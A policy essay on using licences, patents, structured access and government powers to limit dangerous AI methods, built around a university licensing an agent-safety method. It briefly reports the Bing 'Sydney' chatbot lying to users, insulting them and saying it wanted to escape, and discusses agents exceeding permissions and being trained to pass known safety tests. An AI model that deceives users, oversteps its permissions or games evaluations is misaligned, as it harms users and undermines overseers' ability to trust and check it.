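*A Viral License for AI Safety*, by Vendrov and Kozak, suggests making safety terms harder to escape by modelling them on the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes software containing GPL code has to release that software under the GPL too, so the terms still apply however many times people copy the code. Under a similar safety licence, a developer that built on a licensed model would have to accept outside audits, for example, or show a new model to an independent safety researcher before releasing it. Other possible terms would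 require very successful companies to share their profits, or make a developer stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI.

A committee could decide whether a developer had broken the licence, perhaps with the help of an automated test, and lawsuits would be a last resort. Vendrov and Kozak point out that courts in several countries have made large companies comply with the GPL. They also consider letting later versions of the licence replace earlier ones, since not all the necessary safety measures have been invented yet.

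In the comments, one reader objected that large companies avoid GPL code and write their own versions. Vendrov and Kozak answered that the GPL threatens a company's ability to sell proprietary software, while an audit would add only a small cost. This answer is reasonable for audits but, as they acknowledged, it doesn't work for the clause about later versions. That clause would let a third party change a company's obligations, and the company's lawyers would probably tell it to use something else. Another reader doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply.

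Well-resourced companies could easily avoid the licence, because copyright wouldn't hold them to its terms if they rewrote the code themselves. The licence would bind the developers that can't afford to rebuild the work, and these developers seldom have the most powerful models.

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner focused on enforcement in their 2023 *Science* proposal, Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). Schmit and Wagner summarise it in the Undark article *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*. Developers would share models and training data on ethical terms that also apply to anything built from them. They would assign their enforcement rights to a single body, which Schmit and Wagner compare to a patent troll that works for the public. It could issue warnings, fine violators, recall harmful models and reward people who report violations. As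 more developers joined, companies that stayed out would lose access to a growing pool of shared models and data.

CAITE handles the problem of an owner losing interest in enforcing its licence better than the other proposals do. A university with one model and no legal budget can't enforce its terms for years, but a body with thousands of models could hire investigators and spread the cost. Such a body could also develop consistent rules about what counts as a violation, which would have helped the programmers who were unsure about OCB.

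The plan leaves some legal problems open. US courts have rejected copyright suits by companies that acquired only the right to sue, so developers might have to give the body an exclusive licence or part ownership. Courts also tend not to enforce contract terms that punish a breach instead of compensating for it, which would limit the fines. The body would also have to discover the misuse, and it would have no power over anyone who used models from outside the pool. Schmit and Wagner don't settle who would run the body, which is an important question because it could recall other people's models.

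### Patenting dangerous AI methods in order to block them

A bolder idea is to invent dangerous techniques first, patent them and refuse to license them to anyone. A forum post titled *Patent Trolling to Save the World* suggests that altruistic inventors could do this themselves, or that a non-profit could buy their patents at a discount and enforce them in court. Its example is FlashAttention, a way of calculating a transformer's attention with fewer slow transfers between parts of a chip's memory. According to the post, if an activist had patented FlashAttention, transformers would run more slowly, AI would be less profitable and fewer researchers would work on dangerous capabilities.

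The post itself raises the objections that researchers may be exempt, that patents expire after 20 years and apply only in some countries, and that secretive AI laboratories could probably use a patented method without anyone finding out. The research exemption is a smaller problem than the post suggests, at least in the United States, where it covers almost nothing. Twenty years is also a long time in AI. Detecting infringement is a much more serious problem, because if a company ran FlashAttention in its own data centre, customers would notice only that the model was fast.

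An activist with no product to sell would probably also fail to get an injunction. A royalty would make AI slightly more expensive but wouldn't stop anyone. One commenter thought the organisation would need hundreds of millions of dollars before laboratories took it seriously.

The same commenter argued that the lawsuits would make the laboratories build patent portfolios for protection, and so disclose inventions they now keep secret. This persuaded the original poster to give up on the idea for AI. However, a portfolio wouldn't protect against an opponent that makes nothing and so can't be countersued. The campaign could still start a race to publish the dangerous methods it was meant to restrain, because laboratories could stop the activist from patenting a method by publishing it before the activist applied.

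Another commenter compared the plan to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it. The original poster replied that someone will probably invent a profitable technology anyway, while research on viruses depends on grants that governments could withdraw. This distinction is fair for something like FlashAttention, but less convincing for a method with little commercial value, such as one for designing a weapon, because the activist might be the only person looking for it.

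A patent holder suggested avoiding this problem by patenting many ideas without doing the research to make them work, then suing whoever gets one to work. US law doesn't require a working prototype, but a patent on a vague guess could be invalid because it doesn't explain enough. Any detail the applicant adds to make the patent valid also becomes available to everyone else.

A blocking patent might help in a few cases. Suppose a company sells an app that makes nonconsensual intimate images, and the app depends on a procedure that others are about to discover anyway. The company operates openly in the United States and has money to lose. The patent reveals little, the infringement is fairly easy to detect, and a judge may agree that an injunction serves the public. However, the injunction would not stop people who run the procedure on their own computers.

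### Control by access

A developer can avoid most of these problems by never handing over the technique, and instead keeping the model on its own servers and deciding who may send requests to it. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to users it had selected, and OpenAI did the same with the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. A company could likewise use the university's reversed method to train one security-testing agent, let approved testers use the agent, and keep the training method and weights secret.

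Shevlane (2022) calls this *Structured Access*, and explains it by distinguishing between software as information and software as a tool. Someone who has a model's weights can copy, study and change them, while someone who uses the model through an API learns much less about how it works. Shevlane argues that developers can't prevent misuse of a dangerous technique by choosing how much information to release, because people who know enough to use it well generally know enough to misuse it.

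Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers released the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Without that code, people couldn't use the chatbot at all, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without limits. An API would have let Microsoft filter the chatbot's answers and exclude particular users.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could train it to refuse, or turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. They include keeping the weights secret, protecting them from theft, and letting customers adapt the model only in approved ways.

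| | Licence for a patented method or a released model | Access through the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| How the owner learns of misuse | Public evidence, complaints or a lawsuit | Its own records of requests |
| How it stops a user | It asks a court | It closes the account or blocks the request |
| Where this works | In countries where the right is valid | Wherever the user connects from |
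| What users can change | Anything, if they are prepared to break the terms | Only what the developer's systems allow |
| What happens when a new danger appears | People keep the copies they already have | The developer can withdraw the function |
| What happens if someone else invents the same thing | A patent can still apply | The developer has no control over it |

The biggest advantage is probably that the company can act before harm occurs. If a tester asked the university's agent to attack a hospital, the company could block the request in seconds. A patent owner might learn of the attack from the news, and a court case would then take months or years.

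The main weakness of access control is that it doesn't prevent independent invention. Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview, but it can't stop a competitor from training a model with the same abilities and releasing the weights. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by months in general capability, access controls may delay widespread use only briefly. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit. In theory, a patent could block the competitor for much longer, but only if the owner could detect the infringement and win an injunction.

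Access controls can also fail against users who lie. Anthropic has accused companies of copying Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. An attacker could pose as a security tester or break a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Careful identity checks would catch some of these people, but they would also slow down or exclude small companies and researchers with legitimate work.

Access controls also give the developer considerable power. It can cite safety to refuse a competitor or a critic, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the refusal was justified. Shevlane replies that structured access doesn't require companies to make these decisions themselves. They could hand the decisions to another organisation, or governments could regulate them. That would reduce the problem, though the developer would still run the servers and hold most of the evidence about how people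 use the model.

If the university gives a developer an exclusive licence to the reversed method, the developer will have this power instead of the university. The developer will approve the testers, keep the records and decide when to close an account. The university can write restrictions into the contract, but it will see only what the developer agrees to show it.

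## When the licensee has weak safety commitments

The large developer that wants an exclusive licence is still the highest bidder for the university's original method, which keeps agents within their users' permissions. The developer's safety commitments are weak, which might mean that it promises little testing or that it can drop its promises whenever a competitor gets ahead.

A non-exclusive licence to this developer would be a fairly small risk. Its rivals could use the method too, and the university could end the licence without losing the method's only user. An exclusive licence is riskier because customers prefer agents that stay within their permissions, so the careless developer would take business from more careful rivals that can't use the method. If it misused the method, the university could end the licence, but then nobody would use the method until another company had signed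 a contract and learned how to apply it. Knowing this, the developer might not take the threat of termination very seriously.

There is still a decent case for licensing the method to the careless developer. It may run more agents than anyone else, so even half-hearted use of the method could prevent more accidents than perfect use by a small company. The licence may also be the university's only influence over the developer. The university can use it to require the developer to hand over test results that it could otherwise keep private.

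Both arguments support giving the developer a licence, but not an exclusive one. If the developer refuses a non-exclusive licence, the university has to estimate how each choice would affect the total risk.

### How much risk each choice removes

Suppose the method cuts the risk of an incident by 60 per cent in any deployment that uses it properly, and does nothing elsewhere. The careless developer runs 30 per cent of all deployments and uses the method properly in half of them. An exclusive licence for this developer then cuts total risk by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for the other choices, also with invented numbers.

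| University's choice | Deployments that get the method | Proper use among them | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence to the careless developer | 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Exclusive licence to a careful developer | 10 per cent | 95 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| Non-exclusive licences | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Free publication | 70 per cent | 50 per cent | 21 per cent |

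The careless developer does better than the careful one because it is three times as large. It would still do better as long as it used the method properly in more than 32 per cent of its deployments.

Non-exclusive licences remove three times as much risk as the exclusive licence to the careless developer. This ranking would reverse only if proper use among the non-exclusive licensees fell below 17 per cent. The assumption that the method cuts risk by 60 per cent doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every row equally.

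Free publication ranks second only because of the assumption that fewer companies would adopt the method without a contract and the university's practical help. If companies running more than 90 per cent of deployments adopted a free method, publication would rank first. Adoption that wide is quite possible for a method that is easy to apply.

The main argument for exclusivity is that nobody else might pay for the large training run that the method still needs. Even if an exclusive licence guaranteed that the careless developer would finish the method, non-exclusive licences with at least a one in three chance of producing a finished method would remove more risk on average, since a third of 27 per cent is 9 per cent. The university should therefore find out whether several developers, or a government, would share the cost.

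The table also assumes that every deployment is equally risky to begin with, which is unlikely if one developer is careless. If that developer's agents are each three times as risky as everyone else's, it causes 56 per cent of all risk with 30 per cent of the deployments, and an exclusive licence to it cuts total risk by 17 per cent instead of 9. Non-exclusive licences cut total risk by 28 per cent if the developer takes one. If the university refuses to license that developer but still licenses the same other companies, the cut is only 11 per cent, so refusing the least careful company can forfeit most of the reduction.

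### When safer agents lead to more agents

The calculation so far assumes that the number of deployments stays the same. But the method is an enabling technique, so it also makes agents easier to sell. The careless developer uses the method properly only half the time, so its average risk per deployment falls to 0.7 of the original level. If it then doubles its deployments, its own risk becomes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times what it was, and total risk across all developers rises by 12 per cent if the others change nothing.

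| University's choice | Change in total risk if users of the method deploy 25 per cent more agents | Change if they deploy twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence to the careless developer | −4 per cent | +12 per cent |
| Exclusive licence to a careful developer | −5 per cent | −1 per cent |
| Non-exclusive licences | −11 per cent | +36 per cent |
| Free publication | −9 per cent | +28 per cent |

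Non-exclusive licences go from the best choice to the worst when licensees have weak safety commitments. Wide access brings the method's benefits to more companies, but it also leads more companies to deploy extra agents. At 50 per cent proper use, a company's own risk returns to its original level once it deploys 43 per cent more agents. At 95 per cent, it can more than double its deployments before that happens.

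The 36 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic, because the companies in the market are unlikely to all double their deployments at once. Some of the careless developer's new customers would also come from its rivals. If all of them did, and all agents were equally risky at the start, total risk would fall by 18 per cent, because agents that sometimes use the method would replace agents that never do. But the same shift would raise total risk if the rivals' agents had less than 40 per cent of the careless developer's original risk.

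The two most important assumptions are therefore how often licensees use the method properly and how many extra agents they deploy because of it. The method's exact effectiveness matters less. The university can measure effectiveness in its own laboratory, but unfortunately the developer controls most of the evidence about the two more important assumptions.

### Terms that could make the developer more careful

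The university can try to influence both through the contract. A duty to "use reasonable care" would be hard to enforce, because the developer could argue that almost anything was reasonable. A better term would specify a test. For example, it could require the developer to run every new agent on 1,000 tasks that give it a reason and an opportunity to exceed its permissions, and to release the agent only if it does so fewer than five times. The university should write new tasks for each round and keep them secret, because the developer could otherwise train its agents to pass.

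The contract could also bar the developer from increasing its deployments by more than 40 per cent until an audit showed that at least 80 per cent of them used the technique properly. At 80 per cent, the average risk per deployment is 52 per cent of the original, so the developer could nearly double its deployments without increasing the total risk.

Audits work much better if the auditor picks what to inspect. If the developer misuses the method in 10 per cent of its deployments, an auditor who checks 20 at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one misuse. If the developer picks the 20, the result is weak evidence about its other deployments. The auditor would also need access to training logs and settings, since the auditor may not be able to tell from an agent's replies whether the developer applied the method properly.

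The developer may not accept these terms. Suppose strict audits would raise its proper use from 50 to 80 per cent, so that an exclusive licence cut total risk by 14.4 per cent instead of 9. If the developer refused, the university could license the careful developer instead, which would cut risk by 5.7 per cent. On these numbers, and assuming no growth in deployments, the university should insist on audits unless it thinks refusal is more than 62 per cent likely. With no other bidder, that threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. Universities that treat the highest bidder as their only option will probably give up safety terms too easily.

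A breach also has to have consequences for the developer. Ending the licence is a poor penalty when the technique is for safety, because it would take the method away from the company that most needs it, and the developer might keep selling its agents without it. Ending the licence is more useful if customers won't buy the agents without the method, because the developer then has to withdraw them.

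Loss of exclusivity is usually a better penalty than ending the licence. The developer keeps the method, so its agents stay safer, and the university can license everyone else. The threat is also more believable, because the university would gain by carrying it out. Stanford's licence to Google could become non-exclusive if too few people used the search engine, and a safety term could work the same way.

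Suppose exclusivity is worth $50 million to the developer and skipping the tests saves it $20 million. The developer then has a financial reason to run the tests only if it expects at least a 40 per cent chance of losing exclusivity for skipping them. An auditor who finds the breach 88 per cent of the time is enough to create that chance if the university then ends exclusivity at least 46 per cent of the time. A university that depends on the developer's royalties might not do so that often. The contract could therefore end exclusivity automatically when an independent arbitrator confirms a serious breach that the developer has failed to correct within, say, 60 days.

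The university also needs some control over who else gets the method. It can approve each sublicence and require sublicensees to accept the same tests and audits. Otherwise a partner in another country could skip them, even if the developer kept its own promises. A takeover creates a similar problem, because the university may have chosen the licensee for its management, which the buyer can replace. A change-of-control clause lets the university end or renegotiate the licence after a takeover.

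### Whether a safety term is a condition or a promise

Lawyers distinguish between a condition, which limits what the licence permits, and a promise, which the licensee makes in return for the licence. If the university permitted the developer to deploy "only agents that have passed the test", deploying an untested agent would fall outside the licence and infringe the patent. If it instead granted a full licence and had the developer promise to test every agent, deploying an untested one would break the contract, but the developer would still have permission to use the method.

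| | Testing as a condition | Testing as a promise |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does by deploying an untested agent | It infringes the patent | It breaks the contract |
| What money the university can claim | At least a reasonable royalty | The loss it can prove, unless the contract sets a reasonable sum |
| Whom the university can sue | The developer, and possibly customers who use the agent | The developer |
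| What happens if a court invalidates the patent | The condition loses its force | The promise may survive, depending on the contract |

If an untested agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital suffers the loss. The university may be unable to prove any loss of its own, so the developer might owe it very little in damages for breaking a safety promise. The university could reduce this problem by also giving an outside body, such as a government safety institute, the right to enforce the promise.

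US courts have drawn the distinction most clearly in copyright cases. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied free software for controlling model trains without crediting its authors as the licence required. The Federal Circuit treated the requirement as a condition, partly because the licence gave permission "provided that" users met its terms. The company could therefore be liable for infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit treated Blizzard's ban on automated play in the game World of Warcraft as a promise. Players who broke the ban breached their contract but did not infringe copyright.

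The *MDY* court also required a connection between the forbidden act and one of the copyright owner's rights. A patent court might take a similar view. A term limiting which agents the developer may sell concerns the use of the invention, so it could work as a condition. A duty to employ 50 safety researchers looks much more like a promise, whatever the contract calls it.

Conditions have disadvantages for the university too. A developer will pay less for a licence if a small mistake in testing could make its main product infringe the patent. The developer can also challenge the patent without giving up its licence, as the Supreme Court held in *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), and strict conditions give it more reason to. Even if the university wins, a court may order a royalty instead of an injunction, so the developer would pay more but could keep deploying untested agents.

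### What the university loses after a sale

The patent also gives the university less control once the developer sells a product. Under patent exhaustion, an authorised sale ends the owner's patent rights over the item sold. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark sold patented printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed not to reuse or resell them. Another company refilled used cartridges and sold them. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to stop this. Lexmark could only sue the customers for breaking their contracts.

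A licensee's sale of a product can exhaust method patents too. In *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008), LG had licensed its patents to Intel, which sold chips to computer makers. The Supreme Court held that these sales exhausted LG's method patents because the chips embodied the essential parts of the methods.

Suppose the developer sells a hospital a copy of an agent to run on its own computers, and the hospital turns off the safeguards. If the law treats the sale as authorised, the university can't use its patent against the hospital. The developer's contract with the hospital could forbid turning off the safeguards, but the university would have to rely on the developer to enforce that contract.

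The university can do more by limiting which sales the developer may make. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), a company licensed to sell amplifiers only for home use sold some to a business that supplied cinemas. The buyer knew about the limit, and the Supreme Court held that both companies had infringed. The university could likewise permit sales only to customers that have passed a security review. A sale to anyone else would be unauthorised, so it wouldn't exhaust the patent.

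Exhaustion also doesn't let a buyer make new copies. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a farmer bought patented soybeans and grew more from them, and the Supreme Court held that he had infringed. A hospital that copied the agent and sold it to other hospitals might infringe for the same reason, if the university's patent covers the trained agent itself.

The problem mostly disappears if the developer keeps the agent on its own servers. The hospital then buys a service and never receives a copy, so there is no obvious item whose sale could exhaust the patent. The university could require this in the licence. Hosting the agent this way would also make audits easier, because the developer would have records of how its customers used it.

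### What Microsoft did with OpenAI's models

Microsoft's early use of OpenAI's models shows how safety terms can fail even when both companies agree to a review. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later deployment in products, and Microsoft said they had used the process for GPT-4.

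In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot based on GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Today (2023). Users soon found that the chatbot could insult them, lie to them and claim to identify its enemies. In a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared that it loved him, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft quickly limited the chatbot's responses, but Business Today reported that it took months of work to let users have long conversations again without similar responses.

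Fortune reported that some users in India appear to have used the chatbot months before Roose did. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not saying at first that it had tested the chatbot there, or what it might have learned.

In a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval first. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

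A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this at the time. He said the test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, so the denial deserved some weight. But a later book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's board of directors about the test. Hagey and Kokotajlo may have relied on some of the same people, but the claim now seems more likely than not to be true.

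OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. According to the same summary, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The university should therefore have auditors report to it directly, instead of relying on accounts of their findings from the licensee's managers or the university's own.

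The Bing launch is worrying mainly because a warning from OpenAI, which developed the model, apparently didn't delay it. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so it could hardly threaten to end the partnership over a chatbot. The launch doesn't prove that Microsoft was generally careless, though. The chatbot upset people and gave wrong answers, but the reports don't describe a disaster, and Microsoft could restrict it quickly because it ran on Microsoft's servers.

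OpenAI's remedy would have depended heavily on the legal status of the safety board's approval. If Microsoft's licence covered only models the board had approved, an unapproved test would have been outside the licence. If approval was just a procedure the companies had agreed to follow, OpenAI would have had a much weaker remedy. A university that wants a joint safety board should make the board's approval a condition of any deployment, including small public tests.

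### Commitments that can change

The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies at least recognised that a licence to very powerful models needs safety terms. But they didn't say publicly who would decide whether the guardrails were appropriate, or what would happen if Microsoft fell short, though the contract may be more specific. Without such details, Microsoft and OpenAI could disagree in good faith about which guardrails were enough.

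OpenAI didn't mention guardrails when it announced the April 2026 amendment. The companies may have kept the earlier term without repeating it. Outsiders, including competitors and regulators, can't tell what Microsoft has to do before it deploys such a model.

Many contracts could avoid vague wording by referring to a safety policy that the licensee has already published, but the licensee may later weaken that policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a version that took effect in February 2026. Under that version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

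One reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies may end up with the most capable models. The same version also introduced regular risk reports, so it was not weaker in every respect. But a university that had chosen Anthropic as its exclusive licensee largely because of the pause pledge would no longer have that reason. Anthropic would have broken no promise to the university unless their contract included the pledge.

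This matters because Anthropic is one of the developers that talk most about safety. A careful licensee can become less careful during a licence that lasts up to 20 years. If the careful developer's proper use in the example fell from 95 to 50 per cent, its exclusive licence would cut total risk by 3 per cent instead of 5.7 per cent.

The university could attach the developer's safety policy, as it stands on the day of signing, to the contract. The developer could strengthen the policy freely but would need the university's consent to remove a safeguard. Freezing the policy completely would be a mistake, because researchers may find better safeguards or learn that an old one doesn't work. An independent expert could decide whether a change weakened the policy overall. The developer would probably resist giving a university this much say over its whole business, so the clause might have to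 cover only agents that use the licensed method.

### How OpenAI used a takeover clause against SpaceX

The best recent test of a change-of-control clause is OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers that let users choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, and it wanted a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). The takeover made one of OpenAI's customers part of a direct competitor.

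SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It set the cutoff for 12 November, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed, and decided not to give Cursor any new models before then.

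OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its most capable model.

These are good reasons to distrust a business partner, but they are only partly about safety. xAI's violation reportedly involved distillation, which can spread dangerous capabilities but also hurts OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the cutoff mainly as a competitive move and argued that it would strengthen Codex. OpenAI probably had both motives, and the two will always be hard to separate when a clause lets an owner cancel for any reason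 after a takeover.

The threat to cut off OpenAI's models was weaker than it sounded. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. Those users could have switched to another company's model without leaving Cursor. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API accounts, so ending SpaceX's contract would not have kept the models out of its product.

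OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model that OpenAI had given as a reason for leaving.

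In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how SpaceX and its customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical work by both companies made the deal possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* adds that they didn't describe the protections either, and that OpenAI never explained why it changed its mind. Clubic also reports guesses by the technology news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

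If the new protections can detect distillation or limit what programmers do with Astra's most dangerous abilities, the clause worked well, because it gave OpenAI a chance to renegotiate with an owner it hadn't chosen. If the protections are mostly promises of the kind Musk's companies had broken before, OpenAI gave up its best opportunity to leave in exchange for very little. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, but the reference to technical work is mildly encouraging because a technical limit doesn't depend on SpaceX's goodwill.

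The university would have less power than OpenAI in the same position. OpenAI had many other customers and ran the servers itself, so it could have cut SpaceX off without going to court. If a careless company bought the university's exclusive licensee, the buyer would already have the trained agents and the engineers who understood the method. The buyer could keep using them after the licence ended, and the university would have to prove infringement and ask for an injunction to stop it.

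The clause should therefore give the university options besides cancelling. It could require the licensee to give notice before a sale, so that the university could question the buyer while the buyer still needed its cooperation. It could also make the licence non-exclusive on the day of the takeover, unless the buyer accepted the existing audits and tests. The university should also have more than a few weeks to cancel, because a new owner is unlikely to reveal so soon how it will use the method. A year would give the auditors time to inspect agents the new owner had trained.

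## How governments and competition law limit private control

The university's contract with the developer does not bind a government that wants to use the method. Governments can use some inventions without the owner's permission, and can sometimes make an owner license other companies. Most of these powers apply to patents, so they give governments little control over a developer that keeps its weights and training methods secret.

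| Power | When a government can use it | Whether it reaches secret methods and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Government use of patents (US) | Whenever the government or its authorised contractor uses the invention | No, because it excuses infringement but doesn't supply a copy |
| March-in rights (US) | When federal money helped to pay for the invention and one of four grounds applies | No, although a research grant may separately give the government rights in data |
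| Compulsory licence under the TRIPS agreement | When national law allows it, usually after the owner has refused reasonable terms | No |
| Defense Production Act (US) | When the president considers it necessary for national defence | Possibly, but no court has decided whether it can force a developer to hand over or retrain a model |

### Using a patent without permission

When the federal government uses a patented invention, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets the owner sue only for "reasonable and entire compensation", in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects contractors that the government has authorised to use the invention. The government doesn't need to declare an emergency, negotiate first or tell the owner. If a university gave one developer an exclusive licence to a patented method for building AI agents, the Department of Defense could still pay another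 company to build agents with it.

The government has mostly used this power to buy medicines. Around 1960 the military bought cheap copies of patented antibiotics from foreign manufacturers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to do the same with Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved its price. The threat worked because other companies knew how to make the drug. A similar threat would be much weaker against an AI developer whose competitors were legally allowed to use its method but didn't know how.

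A similar rule covers copyright, but neither rule entitles the government to a copy of anything. If an agency obtained a developer's trade secrets and disclosed them, the developer might have a claim for compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

### March-in rights

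The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the government gets a free licence for its own use. The government had such rights in PageRank, for example.

March-in rights go further by letting the funding agency make the university, or its exclusive licensee, license other companies on reasonable terms. The agency needs one of four grounds:

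- Nobody is taking effective steps to bring the invention into use.
- The licensee isn't reasonably meeting health or safety needs.
- The licensee isn't meeting requirements for public use set by federal regulations.
- The licensee has broken a rule that favours manufacturing in the United States.

If the licensee refused to share the university's method and other companies' agents were causing accidents, the health and safety ground would fit best. The agency would have to notify the owner, hear its side and establish the disputed facts. The owner could then appeal. Under the grounds on development and public-use requirements, the agency would have to wait until the appeals ended before enforcing its decision.

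No agency used march-in rights in the Act's first four decades. The National Institutes of Health repeatedly turned down petitions to use them over expensive drugs, including one in 2023 about the prostate cancer drug Xtandi. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use them against Harvard's patents during the university's wider dispute with the Trump administration. A university might therefore worry more about a march-in over politics than about one over its licensee's safety record.

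### Compulsory licences in other countries

The TRIPS agreement sets minimum rules on intellectual property for members of the World Trade Organization. Article 31 lets a government authorise others to use a patent if national law provides for it. The applicant normally has to seek a licence on reasonable commercial terms first, but the government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive and mainly serve the domestic market. The owner must receive adequate payment and be able to seek a review.

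Most of the well-known cases also concern medicines. In 2012 India let the drug company Natco make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar for a 6 per cent royalty. Natco charged about 8,800 rupees for a month's supply, compared with Bayer's 280,000.

Article 31 has stricter rules for semiconductors. A government can license a chip patent only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour, so it couldn't license a patented AI chip to local manufacturers just because its companies wanted cheaper computing power. It could license a patented training method for that reason, but the licensee would still have to work out any details missing from the patent.

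### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, might apply to a model itself. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo, explains that the act lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of others, "allocate materials, services, and facilities", and demand information from industry.

In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make developers of highly capable models report their safety test results, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies used the power over contracts to get masks and ventilators sooner. According to the memo, no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the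 Cold War, perhaps partly because its legal limits are unclear.

If the government placed a priority order for a model without its usual safeguards, the developer could argue that the unrestricted model was a different product. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government could then try the allocation power, but it would be using a law about production to make a company change what it produces. According to the memo, very aggressive uses of the Act were unlikely. The pandemic-era examples looked like its practical limit at the time, but two years later the Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic.

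### Orders to keep an invention secret

Governments may also want to stop a technique from spreading. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. The inventor can appeal and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years.

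Roughly 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals. They can affect university research. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after he and the university protested.

A secrecy order would prevent others from learning the university's hazardous method from a patent application, much as the British Admiralty kept Szilard's chain-reaction patent secret. But the order would not restrict other laboratories that discover the method and never apply for a patent. Calvin and Leung note that governments want AI inventions to be patentable but also want to keep those that matter for national security secret or reserved for themselves. A developer can avoid this conflict by not filing a patent application.

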